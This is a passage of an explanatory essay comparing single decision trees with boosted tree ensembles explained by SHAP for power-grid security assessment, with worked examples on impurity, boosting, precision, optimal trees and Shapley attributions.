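# Single decision trees versus boosted tree ensembles: interpretability and operator trust in critical infrastructure

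## Decision trees, boosted ensembles and the operators who use them

A decision tree is a model that predicts through a sequence of yes/no tests on its inputs. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Either can advise operators, the people who run critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and process plants. Operators act on the model's output or override it. A small tree fits on one page, and an operator can check it test by test. An ensemble of several hundred trees is usually more accurate but too large for anyone to read in full.

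Grid engineers have used decision trees for decades to tell safe operating states from dangerous ones (Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux, *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, 2025). The control room of a transmission grid is therefore a good first case.

### What a grid operator needs to know

A grid is secure when it can withstand faults and the unplanned loss of equipment without disrupting service to its customers. Security assessment means judging whether the grid would survive such a disturbance from its present state. Engineers keep a list of disturbances they consider credible, called contingencies, such as a short circuit on a given line or the sudden loss of a large load. The usual "N-1" standard requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. For each contingency, the model takes a snapshot of the grid (power flows, voltages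 and generation) and labels it secure or insecure.

Operators can also answer the same question by simulating the grid in small time steps through the seconds after the fault, but this takes a great many simulations. Sabot and colleagues describe an earlier study of the French grid that combined 1,980 contingencies with 9,870 grid states. Its almost 20 million simulations took 23 hours on 10,000 processor cores, or about 23 core-hours per grid state. An operator with a hundred such cores would wait about 14 minutes for the result on one snapshot, and much longer to cover the states that weather and demand might produce later in the day. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (Cremer and Strbac, 2019) reports that most operators skip this computation in real time and keep more conservative static limits instead. With a trained model, engineers do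 the slow work in advance by simulating thousands of states and training the model on the results. The model then gives a result at once in the control room.

The operator works to a deadline of minutes. The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation, as adopted in 2017, requires a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. NERC, North America's grid reliability body, sets the interval at 30 minutes in its *Transmission Operations* standard. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the North American assessment as a human judgement on what the software reports, which the operator must still make when the software is down. Models that work from the state before a fault usually run minutes to hours ahead (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, 2026),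 which leaves time for preventive action.

Advice to operators comes too late once a grid collapse has begun. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives the timeline of one such collapse. The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were lost 24 seconds after the first major loss of generation. A minute earlier, about 42% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, was still unused. Operators had to switch the reactors in by hand and did not have time to do so.

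A model can miss a danger, so that the operator leaves the grid in an insecure state and the contingency then happens. It can also raise a false alarm, so that the operator pays for extra generation or rerouted power that the grid did not need. The Iberian blackout gives a rough idea of the harm a missed danger can cause. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025) reports that it affected sixty million people and that power took between six and 24 hours to return. The business lobby CEOE put the lost output at €1.6 billion within two days, according to Insurance Journal's *Companies Count the Costs After Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025); CaixaBank Research estimated less than €400 million.

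Caution has also been expensive. Since the blackout, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has run the system with wider margins. Its parent company, Redeia, put the cost at €711 million up to the end of April 2026 in *Red Eléctrica unveils a new suite of measures* (2026). By September the figure had reached €783 million, according to Vélez's *Red Eléctrica cifra en 783 millones el coste de la operación reforzada* (2026). Power companies and CEOE put it at €2.68 billion, according to Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones* (2026). These sums cover more than a year of continuous caution, not one false alarm, and lost output is a poor measure of what a blackout does to people. Still, a model that raised false alarms all year would be expensive.

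### Growing a tree

Two yes/no inputs are enough to show the method. H is "yes" when a line carries more than 90% of its limit. R is "yes" when reserve power is below the required level. Both are realistic, since the European guideline has operators monitor power flows and reserves, though the 90% mark is only a round number for illustration. Suppose that engineers have simulated one contingency from 20 grid states, with these invented results:

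| H (line above 90% of limit) | R (reserve too low) | Secure states | Insecure states |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 0 |
| no | yes | 4 | 0 |
| yes | no | 2 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 0 | 4 |

The algorithm has to decide which input to test first. It looks for the test that leaves the two resulting groups as unmixed as possible, and a common measure of mixture is Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p$ of the states is insecure,

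$$G = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p).$$

The Gini impurity $G$ is the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture of two labels. For all 20 states together, $p = 0.2$, so $G = 0.32$.

Testing H puts six states on the "yes" side, four of them insecure, with an impurity of 0.444. The 14 states on the "no" side are all secure, so their impurity is 0. Weighting each side by its size gives a total impurity of 6/20 × 0.444 = 0.133. Testing R puts eight states on the "yes" side, four of them insecure, with an impurity of 0.5, and 12 secure states on the "no" side, for a weighted total of 8/20 × 0.5 = 0.2. The algorithm tests H first because its weighted impurity is lower.

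It then treats each group as a new table. The 14 states without a heavily loaded line need no further test. Among the other six, R separates the two secure states from the four insecure ones, and the tree is complete:

- H no: secure.
- H yes, R no: secure.
- H yes, R yes: insecure.

The first test, on H, is the root. Each end point gives a prediction and is called a leaf, and the tests and answers from the root to a leaf form a path. The tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path, which is two here. Each path can be read as a rule that an operator could compare with experience, such as "this contingency is dangerous when a line runs near its limit and reserves are short." If a leaf contains both secure and insecure training states, the insecure share can serve as a probability of insecurity.

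Real trees have many more inputs. The test grid of Arowolo and colleagues has 68 connection points and 272 measurements per state, and for a continuous measurement the algorithm must also choose the cut-off. It picks the best single test at each step and never revisits an earlier choice, so the finished tree may not be the best possible. A single tree can also be hard to read. Arowolo and colleagues let their trees grow to depths between 3 and 20. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves, which a patient person can go through, but each extra level can double the number. Operators also usually need a separate model for each contingency, because that is how the models are normally trained, and a large grid may have hundreds or thousands of contingencies. An operator who asks for one readable tree may therefore receive one for each contingency.

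### Adding trees together

Gradient boosting, the usual way to build a boosted ensemble, starts from a constant score and improves it one tree at a time:

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the set of inputs for one grid state, $F_{m-1}(x)$ is the score after $m-1$ trees, and $h_m(x)$ is the output of tree number $m$, which is a number instead of a label. The learning rate $\eta$ (eta) is a small positive factor that keeps any one tree from changing the score too much. After the last tree, say number $M$, a sigmoid function turns the summed score into a probability that the state is insecure:

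$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_M(x)}}$$

A score of 0 means 50%; large positive scores approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%.

The 20 invented states show what one round does. Four in 20 are insecure, so the starting score is $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.386$, which gives every state a probability of 20%. The errors are then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for each insecure state and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for each secure one. Let the first tree consist of a single test on H, and let each leaf output the average error of its states. That is 0.467 where a line is heavily loaded and −0.2 elsewhere. With $\eta = 0.3$ the probability rises from 20% to 22.3% in the first group and falls to 19.1% in the second. The next tree works on the errors that remain. (Widely used software such as XGBoost computes the leaf values with a more refined formula, but the logic is the same.)

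Ensembles get large because they are built in small steps of this kind. Arowolo and colleagues tried XGBoost with 100 to 400 trees of depth 3 to 8. The largest of these ensembles can have up to 400 × 256, or 102,400, leaves, and each of its predictions is a sum over 400 paths. A reader can still follow each path as easily as before, but cannot hold the whole sum in mind.

A random forest also combines many trees, but the algorithm grows each one independently on resampled data, rather than to correct earlier trees, and then averages their outputs or takes a vote.

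The operator still needs a yes or a no, and the sensible cut-off is rarely 50%. Cremer and Strbac, who used an older form of boosting called AdaBoost, first fitted a sigmoid on separate data so that the scores would match observed frequencies. They then derived a cut-off from the two kinds of cost. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of a missed danger, $C_{\text{false}}$ that of a false alarm, and $q$ the probability that the contingency occurs. The model should call a state secure only if its probability of being secure exceeds

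$$z = \frac{C_{\text{miss}}\, q}{C_{\text{miss}}\, q + C_{\text{false}}\,(1-q)}.$$

If a miss costs a thousand times as much as a false alarm and the contingency has a 1% chance, $z$ is about 0.91, and the alarm sounds once the probability of insecurity reaches 9%. If a storm raises the contingency's chance to 10%, the threshold falls to about 1%, without any need to retrain the model. However, Cremer and Strbac concede that the costs and the contingency's probability are all hard to estimate.

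### Recall, precision and rare dangers

Recall is the share of insecure states that the model flags, so low recall means missed dangers. Precision is the share of flagged states that are truly insecure, so low precision means false alarms.

Sabot and colleagues published counts that show how far the two can diverge. To save computing time, they screened simulated scenarios with engineering formulas (not a trained model) and ran full simulations only for those that looked insecure. The arithmetic is the same for any alarm:

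| | Flagged as insecure | Passed as secure |
|---|---|---|
| Truly insecure | 3,400 | 85 |
| Truly secure | 62,400 | 77,800 |

Recall is 3,400 out of 3,485, or 97.6%. Precision is 3,400 out of 65,800, or 5.2%, so about 19 flags in 20 were false. This low precision was acceptable for the purpose because a false flag only led to an unnecessary simulation of about nine seconds. In a control room, it would use up an operator's attention or a power station's fuel. Recall also gives every miss equal weight, although the 85 missed scenarios were 2.4% of the insecure ones and carried 4% of the total risk.

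Accuracy, the share of scenarios labelled correctly, would be misleading here. The screening was 56.5% accurate, while a rule that labelled every scenario secure would have been 97.6% accurate without identifying any insecure scenarios.

This rare-event problem affects training as well as scoring. A learning algorithm that minimises total error can do well by neglecting the rare class. For one contingency in the study by Arowolo and colleagues, only 1% of the states were insecure, and an existing linear method that covers many contingencies at once caught 3.1% of them. Arowolo and colleagues instead used TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had pretrained on synthetic tables, and it caught 58.9%. (They treat "secure" as the positive class, so they call this figure specificity.) One remedy is to give insecure states more weight. Cremer and Strbac point out that counting each insecure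 state three times has the same effect as tripling the penalty for missing one.

Another remedy is to simulate more dangerous states, because grid records contain few of them, as Giraud, Charles and colleagues observe in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (2025). Balanced data help a model learn, but testing on them overstates its precision on a real grid. For example, suppose a model catches 95% of insecure states and wrongly flags 5% of secure ones. Its precision is 95% on a test set split evenly between secure and insecure states, but only about 16% on a grid that is insecure 1% of the time.

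### Trust, reliance and two ways to explain

Operators trust a model when they believe it is good, and rely on it when they do what it advises. They often do one without the other. An operator with eight minutes left may follow a model they doubt, and another may trust the model but overrule it because a written procedure requires it. To protect the grid, operators need to rely on the model appropriately, which means following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring appropriate reliance requires comparing a record of operators' decisions with the actual state of the grid. Writing on explainability often fails to distinguish trust from reliance. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, expects transparent models to foster trust and does not ask separately whether operators then make better decisions.

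Wala distinguishes models that people can read from explanations that a second method adds afterwards. In a small tree, the path the operator reads is the computation that produced the prediction. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a study of automated grid switching, the first splits of the single tree translate into operating rules, while a random forest for the same task was vastly larger. An explanation added afterwards is a separate computation about the model. It can be exact about one aspect of a prediction and leave out others, so its user has to know what it measures.

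There are four positions on what an operator should be given. The first is to use only a single readable tree. The second is to use the boosted ensemble with SHAP values, which give a number for each input's contribution to a prediction. The third is to turn the ensemble into something readable, such as a surrogate tree, which is a single tree that imitates the ensemble's predictions. The fourth is to rely on proofs and tests of how the model behaves, whether or not anyone can read it.

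## The case for one readable tree

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the standard argument for using only a readable model. She argues that an explanation added to a complicated model cannot be fully faithful to it, and that a simple model is often just as accurate. Most of her examples come from criminal justice, medicine and lending, but one comes from a power grid.

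### Why an added explanation falls short

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the complicated one. If the simpler model agreed with the original on every input, people could use the readable model and would not need the original. So if they still need the original, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one in ten of the original's predictions.

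An operator could catch such cases by running both models on the current grid state and comparing the outputs, but two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. However, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model can imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. The same could happen on a grid, where total demand and the load on a given line tend to rise together. A simple imitation might attribute an alarm to high demand when the ensemble had relied on the line's load. The operator might then cut demand in a place that does not relieve the line.

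A readable model also helps when people know something the model does not include. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this. Similarly, a grid operator who hears that a repair crew is about to switch out a line has to know whether the model already includes the switching to adjust its advice sensibly, and a small tree makes that easy to check.

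The fidelity argument is sound for explanations that imitate the model, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. A feature attribution such as SHAP is not meant to reproduce the model. Rudin would call many such outputs "summaries of predictions", and she objects that they may leave out too much to be useful, not that they are wrong. A day's peak load, for example, is accurate and useful even though it leaves out the rest of the load curve. Her argument therefore rules out a complete explanation that is simpler than the model. A partial explanation may still be good enough, depending on what the operator wants to do with it.

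### Whether a simple model can be accurate enough

In Rudin's account, the Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given class that predict nearly as well on the same data as the best model, for instance a boosted ensemble. She argues that a finite dataset rarely singles out one model, and many different models may fit it almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler function can approximate closely. That simpler function is then also in the set, and is both readable and accurate.

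She offers this as a hypothesis, citing evidence that quite different algorithms often perform similarly on tabular data with meaningful variables. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

Rudin took part in a large project to predict failures of New York City's electrical grid, including events in Manhattan's manholes. The data included free-text trouble tickets, accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Performance improved more when the team read the models, noticed errors in the data or false assumptions about the data, and processed the data again. At the end of this process, the most accurate models were sparse,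 meaning they had few terms.

This evidence is useful because it comes from a working power network, but Rudin describes it in one paragraph without a table of results. The task was also to predict failures in old equipment, not to decide within minutes whether a grid would survive a fault. This difference matters for the Rashomon argument because records of cable failures are noisy, and noise lets many models do equally well. In simulated security assessment, as Arowolo and colleagues point out, the state before the fault and the details of the fault fully determine the label. Engineers can also simulate more states, each of which may eliminate models that fitted the earlier ones. The Rashomon set is therefore probably smaller for a grid simulator than for court data, and there is less assurance that it contains a readable tree.

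### Finding the best small tree

Rudin also objects to the usual comparison, in which a modern network is tested against a decision tree grown by a method from 1984. Such a tree is a poor guide to how well the best available tree would perform. The older method is greedy, choosing one test at a time as described in the previous section, and she writes that it can produce 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate.

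Greedy growth fails most clearly when two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a state is insecure when exactly one of two switches is closed. Testing either switch alone leaves secure and insecure states evenly mixed in both groups, so the algorithm may first split on an irrelevant input that looks slightly better by chance. A tree limited to two levels then has only one level left, which is too few to test both switches.

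The alternative is to score whole trees. For a tree $T$ and $N$ training states, the usual objective is

$$L(T) = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{N} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ (lambda) is the amount of training error that the designer will accept in return for one leaf fewer. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the 20 invented grid states from the previous section, where H stands for a heavily loaded line and R for low reserves, give these scores:

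| Tree | Errors | Leaves | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "secure" | 4 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Test R only | 4 | 2 | 0.24 |
| Test H only | 2 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Test H, then R | 0 | 3 | 0.06 |

Finding the minimum is hard because there are so many possible trees. With $k$ yes/no inputs and depth $d$, an exact search may face on the order of $(2k)^d$ subproblems. For 272 inputs and depth 5, that is about 48 trillion, even with only one cut-off for each measurement. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) presented what they describe as the first practical algorithm for optimal trees on yes/no inputs. It uses mathematical bounds to shrink the search and data structures that make each step fast.

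The search method, branch and bound, discards whole families of trees without building them. For example, the tree that tests H and then R scores 0.06. Suppose a third input, strong wind, divides the 20 states into two groups of ten, each with two insecure states. Each group then adds at least 0.04 to the score if it is split further, or 0.12 if it stays a single leaf with two errors. Any tree that starts with wind therefore scores at least 0.08, which is worse than 0.06, so the algorithm can drop all such trees at once, however many further tests they might contain. It also stores its results, because different orders of tests often lead to the same group of states.

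Trees that start with R have a lower bound of exactly 0.06. They cannot beat the tree already found, so a search for one best tree can drop them as well. But the tree that tests R and then H reaches 0.06, so even this toy problem has two equally good trees, and a search for the whole Rashomon set has to keep both.

This objective also works poorly when insecure states are rare. If only 1% of states are insecure and $\lambda$ is 0.01, a tree that always predicts "secure" scores 0.02, and no tree with two or more leaves can score lower. An engineer would have to use a much smaller penalty or give insecure states more weight.

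Exact search remained slow, and *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster algorithm, SPLIT. In trees close to the optimum, the tests near the leaves tend to be the ones a greedy algorithm would have chosen, while greedy choices near the root do more damage. SPLIT therefore searches all combinations of tests for the top levels only, and scores each combination as if greedy growth completed the tree. It keeps the best top, then replaces each greedy lower part with an optimal one. A faster variant, LicketySPLIT, fixes one test at a time in this way and repeats the procedure in each branch. Its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs instead of exponentially with depth.

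On a dataset of bicycle rentals, with trees of depth up to 5, the exact program GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. Babbar and colleagues report that SPLIT was often more than 100 times faster than its competitors, with a negligible loss of accuracy. For very small trees, every method finished in about a second, and SPLIT was sometimes slower. The speed on larger trees would matter to a grid operator who needs a tree for each contingency. At the speeds measured on the bicycle data, one computer would need more than 11 days to produce a thousand trees with GOSDT, under three hours with SPLIT and about 17 minutes with LicketySPLIT.

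The gain in accuracy over greedy trees is more modest. Earlier studies that Babbar and colleagues cite found an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, and a gap of up to ten on some datasets. "Optimal" here means only that the tree is optimal on the training data, with inputs already converted into yes/no form. In the experiments, the candidate cut-offs for continuous measurements came from a reference ensemble of trees, so even the readable tree was designed with the help of an ensemble.

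A related algorithm, RESPLIT, approximates the whole Rashomon set of trees. On the bicycle data it returned 380 trees, of which 370 were within 0.01 of the best objective. An engineer could choose a tree whose inputs operators can see on their screens, or whose rules agree with known physics. Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, though it also means that a tree may change a lot after retraining. The count does not show that a tree can match an ensemble, because Babbar and colleagues compare the trees in their set only with the best tree. If the best tree performs much worse than the ensemble, all 370 do too.

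### From a path to a preventive action

Sabot and colleagues recount that, long before this research, grid engineers used trees to write security rules and to help planners schedule generation more safely. Giraud and colleagues cite a tree that produced operating rules against voltage collapse on the French transmission grid by sorting states according to whether they kept the required voltage margin. Another tree they cite dealt with generators losing step with one another. It counted a state as stable if the generators' rotor angles stayed within 180 degrees of each other ten seconds after the fault cleared.

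This kind of rule comes from comparing paths. In the toy tree, the alarm path differs from each of the two secure paths by one answer, so the operator can clear the alarm by rerouting power away from the line or by bringing in more reserve. Planning software can use the same cut-offs as limits on the quantities it schedules.

For larger trees, a computer can make the list by comparing the alarm path with every path that ends in "secure", noting which inputs conflict, and keeping the smallest sets of conflicting inputs. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) calls such a set a contrastive explanation and shows that a tree has no more of these sets than paths, so a computer can find them all quickly. The operator still has to choose among them, because some inputs, such as the wind, are beyond anyone's control, and the shortest remedy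 may not be the cheapest. Rudin makes the same point about loan applicants, who may find it easier to save money than to get a better-paid job.

The remedy also needs checking before anyone relies on it. Rerouting power changes the flows on other lines, which may move the grid to a different path of the same tree or set off the alarm for another contingency. The cut-off also needs to be accurate, because the operator will aim for the safe side of it. Giraud and colleagues therefore recommend simulating many states close to the security boundary, and found that a tree trained on such states also classified states far from the boundary accurately. Arowolo and colleagues warn that a change in the grid's layout can invalidate the whole tree, including its rules.

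Sabot and colleagues chose a different readable model, a linear boundary with very few inputs, to find out why certain contingencies were dangerous. They could put readability ahead of accuracy because long-term planners can also rely on the full simulations, whereas an operator with a few minutes to decide usually cannot.

### Redundant tests on a path

Izza and colleagues dispute an assumption made so far, that a path is a good explanation of its own prediction. For example, another contingency is dangerous if a line is heavily loaded (H) or if reserves are low (R). The tree tests H first and raises the alarm if it is true; otherwise it tests R and raises the alarm if that is true. When H is false and R is true, the path to the alarm is "line not heavily loaded, reserves low". But low reserves are enough by themselves, because the alarm would also have sounded if the line had been heavily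 loaded.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. For a model $f$, a state $v$ and a set of inputs $Z$, this means that

$$\text{for every state } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in Z \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v).$$

Izza and colleagues look for sets from which nothing more can be removed. They also use the ranges on the path instead of exact values, so a reason might be "flow above 90%" rather than "flow at 93.4%". In the example, R alone is the sufficient reason, and the test on H is redundant.

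They prove that no tree-growing algorithm can always avoid this. Suppose a state is dangerous if any one of $m$ warning signs is present. Whichever sign a tree tests first, "yes" means the state is dangerous and "no" leaves the same problem with one sign fewer. The last sign therefore sits at the end of a path of $m$ tests, although that sign alone is a sufficient reason for the alarm. With ten warning signs, if only the last is present, the operator would read nine irrelevant "no" answers before the "yes" that matters. Reordering the tests or penalizing leaves does not help, because every exact tree for this problem has such a path, including the smallest.

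Redundancy was also common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, IAI, which aims at interpretable trees, and the older ITI. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant input. All 24 example trees they collected, mainly from textbooks and surveys, also had some redundancy. In four published trees from optimal sparse algorithms, including the one by Hu and colleagues, between 55% and 75% of paths had a redundant input, though those trees had only five to nine leaves each. These figures don't measure how often an operator would meet a redundant path, which depends on the states the grid actually enters.

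A simple algorithm removes the unnecessary inputs from an explanation. It takes the inputs on a path one at a time and tentatively lets each vary freely. It then searches the tree, following both branches wherever it meets a free input. If it can reach a leaf with a different prediction, the input stays in the explanation; otherwise the algorithm drops it. In the example, freeing H leads only to alarms, so the algorithm drops H. Freeing R as well makes a "secure" leaf reachable, so R stays.

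Cleaning up one path takes time proportional to the size of the tree times the number of inputs. Cleaning up a whole IAI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one. Cleaning up an ITI tree took 0.29 seconds. The result is exact, but it may not be the shortest possible reason, which is much harder to compute.

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, decision trees should not be called interpretable. The evidence supports a milder conclusion, that designers should not show operators raw paths as reasons. A redundant test wastes attention, and it may suggest that the light load on the line contributed to the danger. But it is still a true record of what the tree computed, and removing it takes almost no work.

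The full path also helps an operator choose a remedy. In the example, low reserves explain the alarm, but restoring them makes the state secure only because the line is not heavily loaded. An operator who saw only "reserves low" might restore the reserves, let the line's load rise, and be surprised by a second alarm. A good display would show the sufficient reason for the alarm and, separately, all the conditions a secure state must meet.

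### How large a tree an operator can read

No study cited here measured how large a tree grid operators can understand. Rudin refers to the classic estimate that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Babbar and colleagues cite two user studies in which trees with fewer leaves were easier to understand. In one of them, people also found deep trees with few leaves more interpretable than shallow trees with the same number. The number of leaves is therefore a better measure of size than depth, but neither finding gives a maximum number.

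How large a readable tree can be depends on who is reading it and when. During a shift, the operator needs to read only one path, and the estimate of seven suggests a limit of five to nine conditions, not counting redundant ones. Before the tree goes into service, an engineer needs to check all of it. In a full tree of depth 7, no path has more than seven conditions, but the engineer has 128 leaves to check, four times as many as in a full tree of depth 5.

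If each of a hundred contingencies has its own tree with 32 leaves, there are 3,200 paths, and few people would review them with care. It may be enough to read the trees for the contingencies that carry the most risk. On the test grid of Sabot and colleagues, ten of the 708 contingencies accounted for more than 40% of the total risk, and ten such trees have 320 paths. Reviewing these would be long but feasible, and the remaining contingencies would need another safeguard.

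Some problems need trees far larger than this. Izza and colleagues examined an ITI tree with 9,969 nodes and a depth of 60. One path of 48 tests could be reduced to a sufficient reason with nine inputs, about as many as an operator could take in. No engineer could have checked the whole tree beforehand, so operators would get exact reasons for single alarms but not the overall view that Rudin wants from a readable model.

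## The case for a boosted ensemble explained with SHAP

A boosted ensemble usually predicts better than a very large tree, and its individual alarms can also be explained. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, therefore keep the most accurate ensemble unchanged and compute how much each input contributed to each prediction. Their method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), and the TreeSHAP algorithm makes it fast for trees.

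### Why keep the ensemble

On three medical datasets, boosted ensembles predicted better than linear models and neural networks. One of the ensembles, which predicted deaths among 14,407 people from 79 inputs, had 6,765 trees. Nobody could read that many trees, but Lundberg and colleagues argue that an explanation can still be faithful to such a model if it covers only one prediction at a time.

They also argue that a simple model can be readable and still mislead. Using real health records, they simulated a risk that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more U-shaped, a linear model put more weight on irrelevant inputs correlated with those two, while the boosted ensemble used only age and body mass index throughout. This is a fair warning against assuming that a readable model is true, but it is weaker evidence against a small decision tree,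 because a tree can roughly represent a U-shape with two tests and a linear model cannot represent one at all.

Kruse, Schäfer and Witthaut (2021) apply the argument to power grids in *Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI*. They agree with Rudin that a black box is a security risk in a power system, but they think SHAP reduces the risk enough to justify keeping the ensemble.

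### Dividing a score among the inputs

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In SHAP the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the present state and its average output. The method needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the output to expect when only the inputs in a set $S$ are known. The original definition is

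$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the present state and $X$ is a random state. The SHAP value of input $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $M$ inputs. In words, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how far the expected output moves when it reveals input $i$, and averages that movement over every possible order.

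This formula is the only one that has all three of these properties. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. An input that never changes $v$ gets a SHAP value of zero. Under the third property, called consistency, if engineers change a model so that an input contributes more, that input's SHAP value cannot fall.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses two small trees to show that older methods lacked consistency. The first tree gives a disease risk of 80 to a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. The second adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, so cough matters more. One older method follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each input with the change in expected output at its test. For a patient with both symptoms, the credit for cough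 falls from 40 in the first tree to 25 in the second because cough has moved to the root. The SHAP value for cough rises from 30 to 35. When 34 people recruited online divided the first tree's risk between the symptoms themselves, they most often split it equally, as SHAP does.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

For an operator, the difficulty starts when the attribution has to lead to an action. As in the earlier examples, H stands for a heavily loaded line and R for low reserves. Suppose now that H and R are independent and that each is true half the time. Two models give these scores, where $[H]$ is 1 if H is true and 0 otherwise, and a positive score is an alarm:

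$$A = -3 + 2[H] + 5[H \text{ and } R]$$

$$B = -5.5 + 5.75[H] + 3.75[R]$$

| Line heavily loaded (H) | Reserves low (R) | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | −5.5 |
| no | yes | −3 | −1.75 |
| yes | no | −1 | 0.25 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 4 |

Both models have a mean score of −0.75, and both score 4 when H and R are true. In model A, revealing H first raises the expected score from −0.75 to 1.5, a rise of 2.25. Revealing H after R raises it from 0.5 to 4, a rise of 3.5. The SHAP value of H is the average of these two rises, 2.875. The same calculation gives 1.875 for R, and the two SHAP values add up to 4.75, the difference between the mean and the score of 4. Model B has the same SHAP values for H and R.

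An operator would therefore see the same display for both models. But restoring the reserve lowers model A's score to −1, which clears the alarm, and model B's only to 0.25, which does not. Subtracting R's SHAP value from the score predicts neither result, since it gives 2.125 for both models. A SHAP value compares the present reading with an average over possible readings, whereas restoring the reserve changes it to one particular reading. So an operator cannot tell from the attributions which action will work.

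SHAP interaction values recover part of what is missing. They give each pair of inputs its own share. When the inputs in a set $S$ are already known, the joint effect of two further inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}(S) = v(S) + v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}).$$

It measures how much more the two inputs do together than separately. Let $\bar d_{ij}(s)$ be its average over all sets of $s$ other inputs. The interaction value is half the average of these averages:

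$$\Phi_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\bar d_{ij}(0) + \bar d_{ij}(1) + \dots + \bar d_{ij}(M-2)}{M-1}$$

Each of the two inputs gets this half, and what remains of an input's SHAP value is its main effect. For the two models this gives:

| | Main effect of H | Main effect of R | H and R together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Model B | 2.875 | 1.875 | 0 |

The operator can now see that low reserves matter in model A partly because the line is heavily loaded. The table still does not show whether restoring the reserve would clear the alarm. Running the model again with the reserve restored would show this directly and takes a fraction of a second, but for an action such as rerouting power, someone first has to calculate the new flows on every line. A display could also show only a few of the interaction values, because the 272 measurements of Arowolo and colleagues'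 test grid form 36,856 pairs.

### How TreeSHAP works

Those 272 measurements have $2^{272}$ subsets, too many to apply the Shapley formula directly. TreeSHAP gets the same result in a number of steps proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the greatest depth. For 400 trees of depth 8, $TLD^2$ is about 6.6 million. Lundberg and colleagues report that explaining one prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 inputs took 0.08 seconds. At that speed, a control room with a separate ensemble for each of a thousand contingencies could explain all thousand predictions for one grid state in 80 seconds.

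The small tree from the first section, which tests H and then R, shows how TreeSHAP works. The tree outputs 1 for insecure and 0 for secure, and in the example state both H and R are true. TreeSHAP sends every set of known inputs down the tree. At the test on H, a set that contains H goes to the "yes" branch because H is true in this state. A set without H splits between the branches in proportion to the 20 invented training states, with 6/20 going to "yes" and 14/20 to "no". At the test on R, a set without R splits 4/6 to 2/6 in the same way.

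The share of each set that reaches the "insecure" leaf is then 1 when both inputs are known, 4/6 when only H is known, 6/20 when only R is known and 4/20 when neither is known. Because every other leaf outputs 0, these shares are the four values of $v(S)$ used in the Shapley formula.

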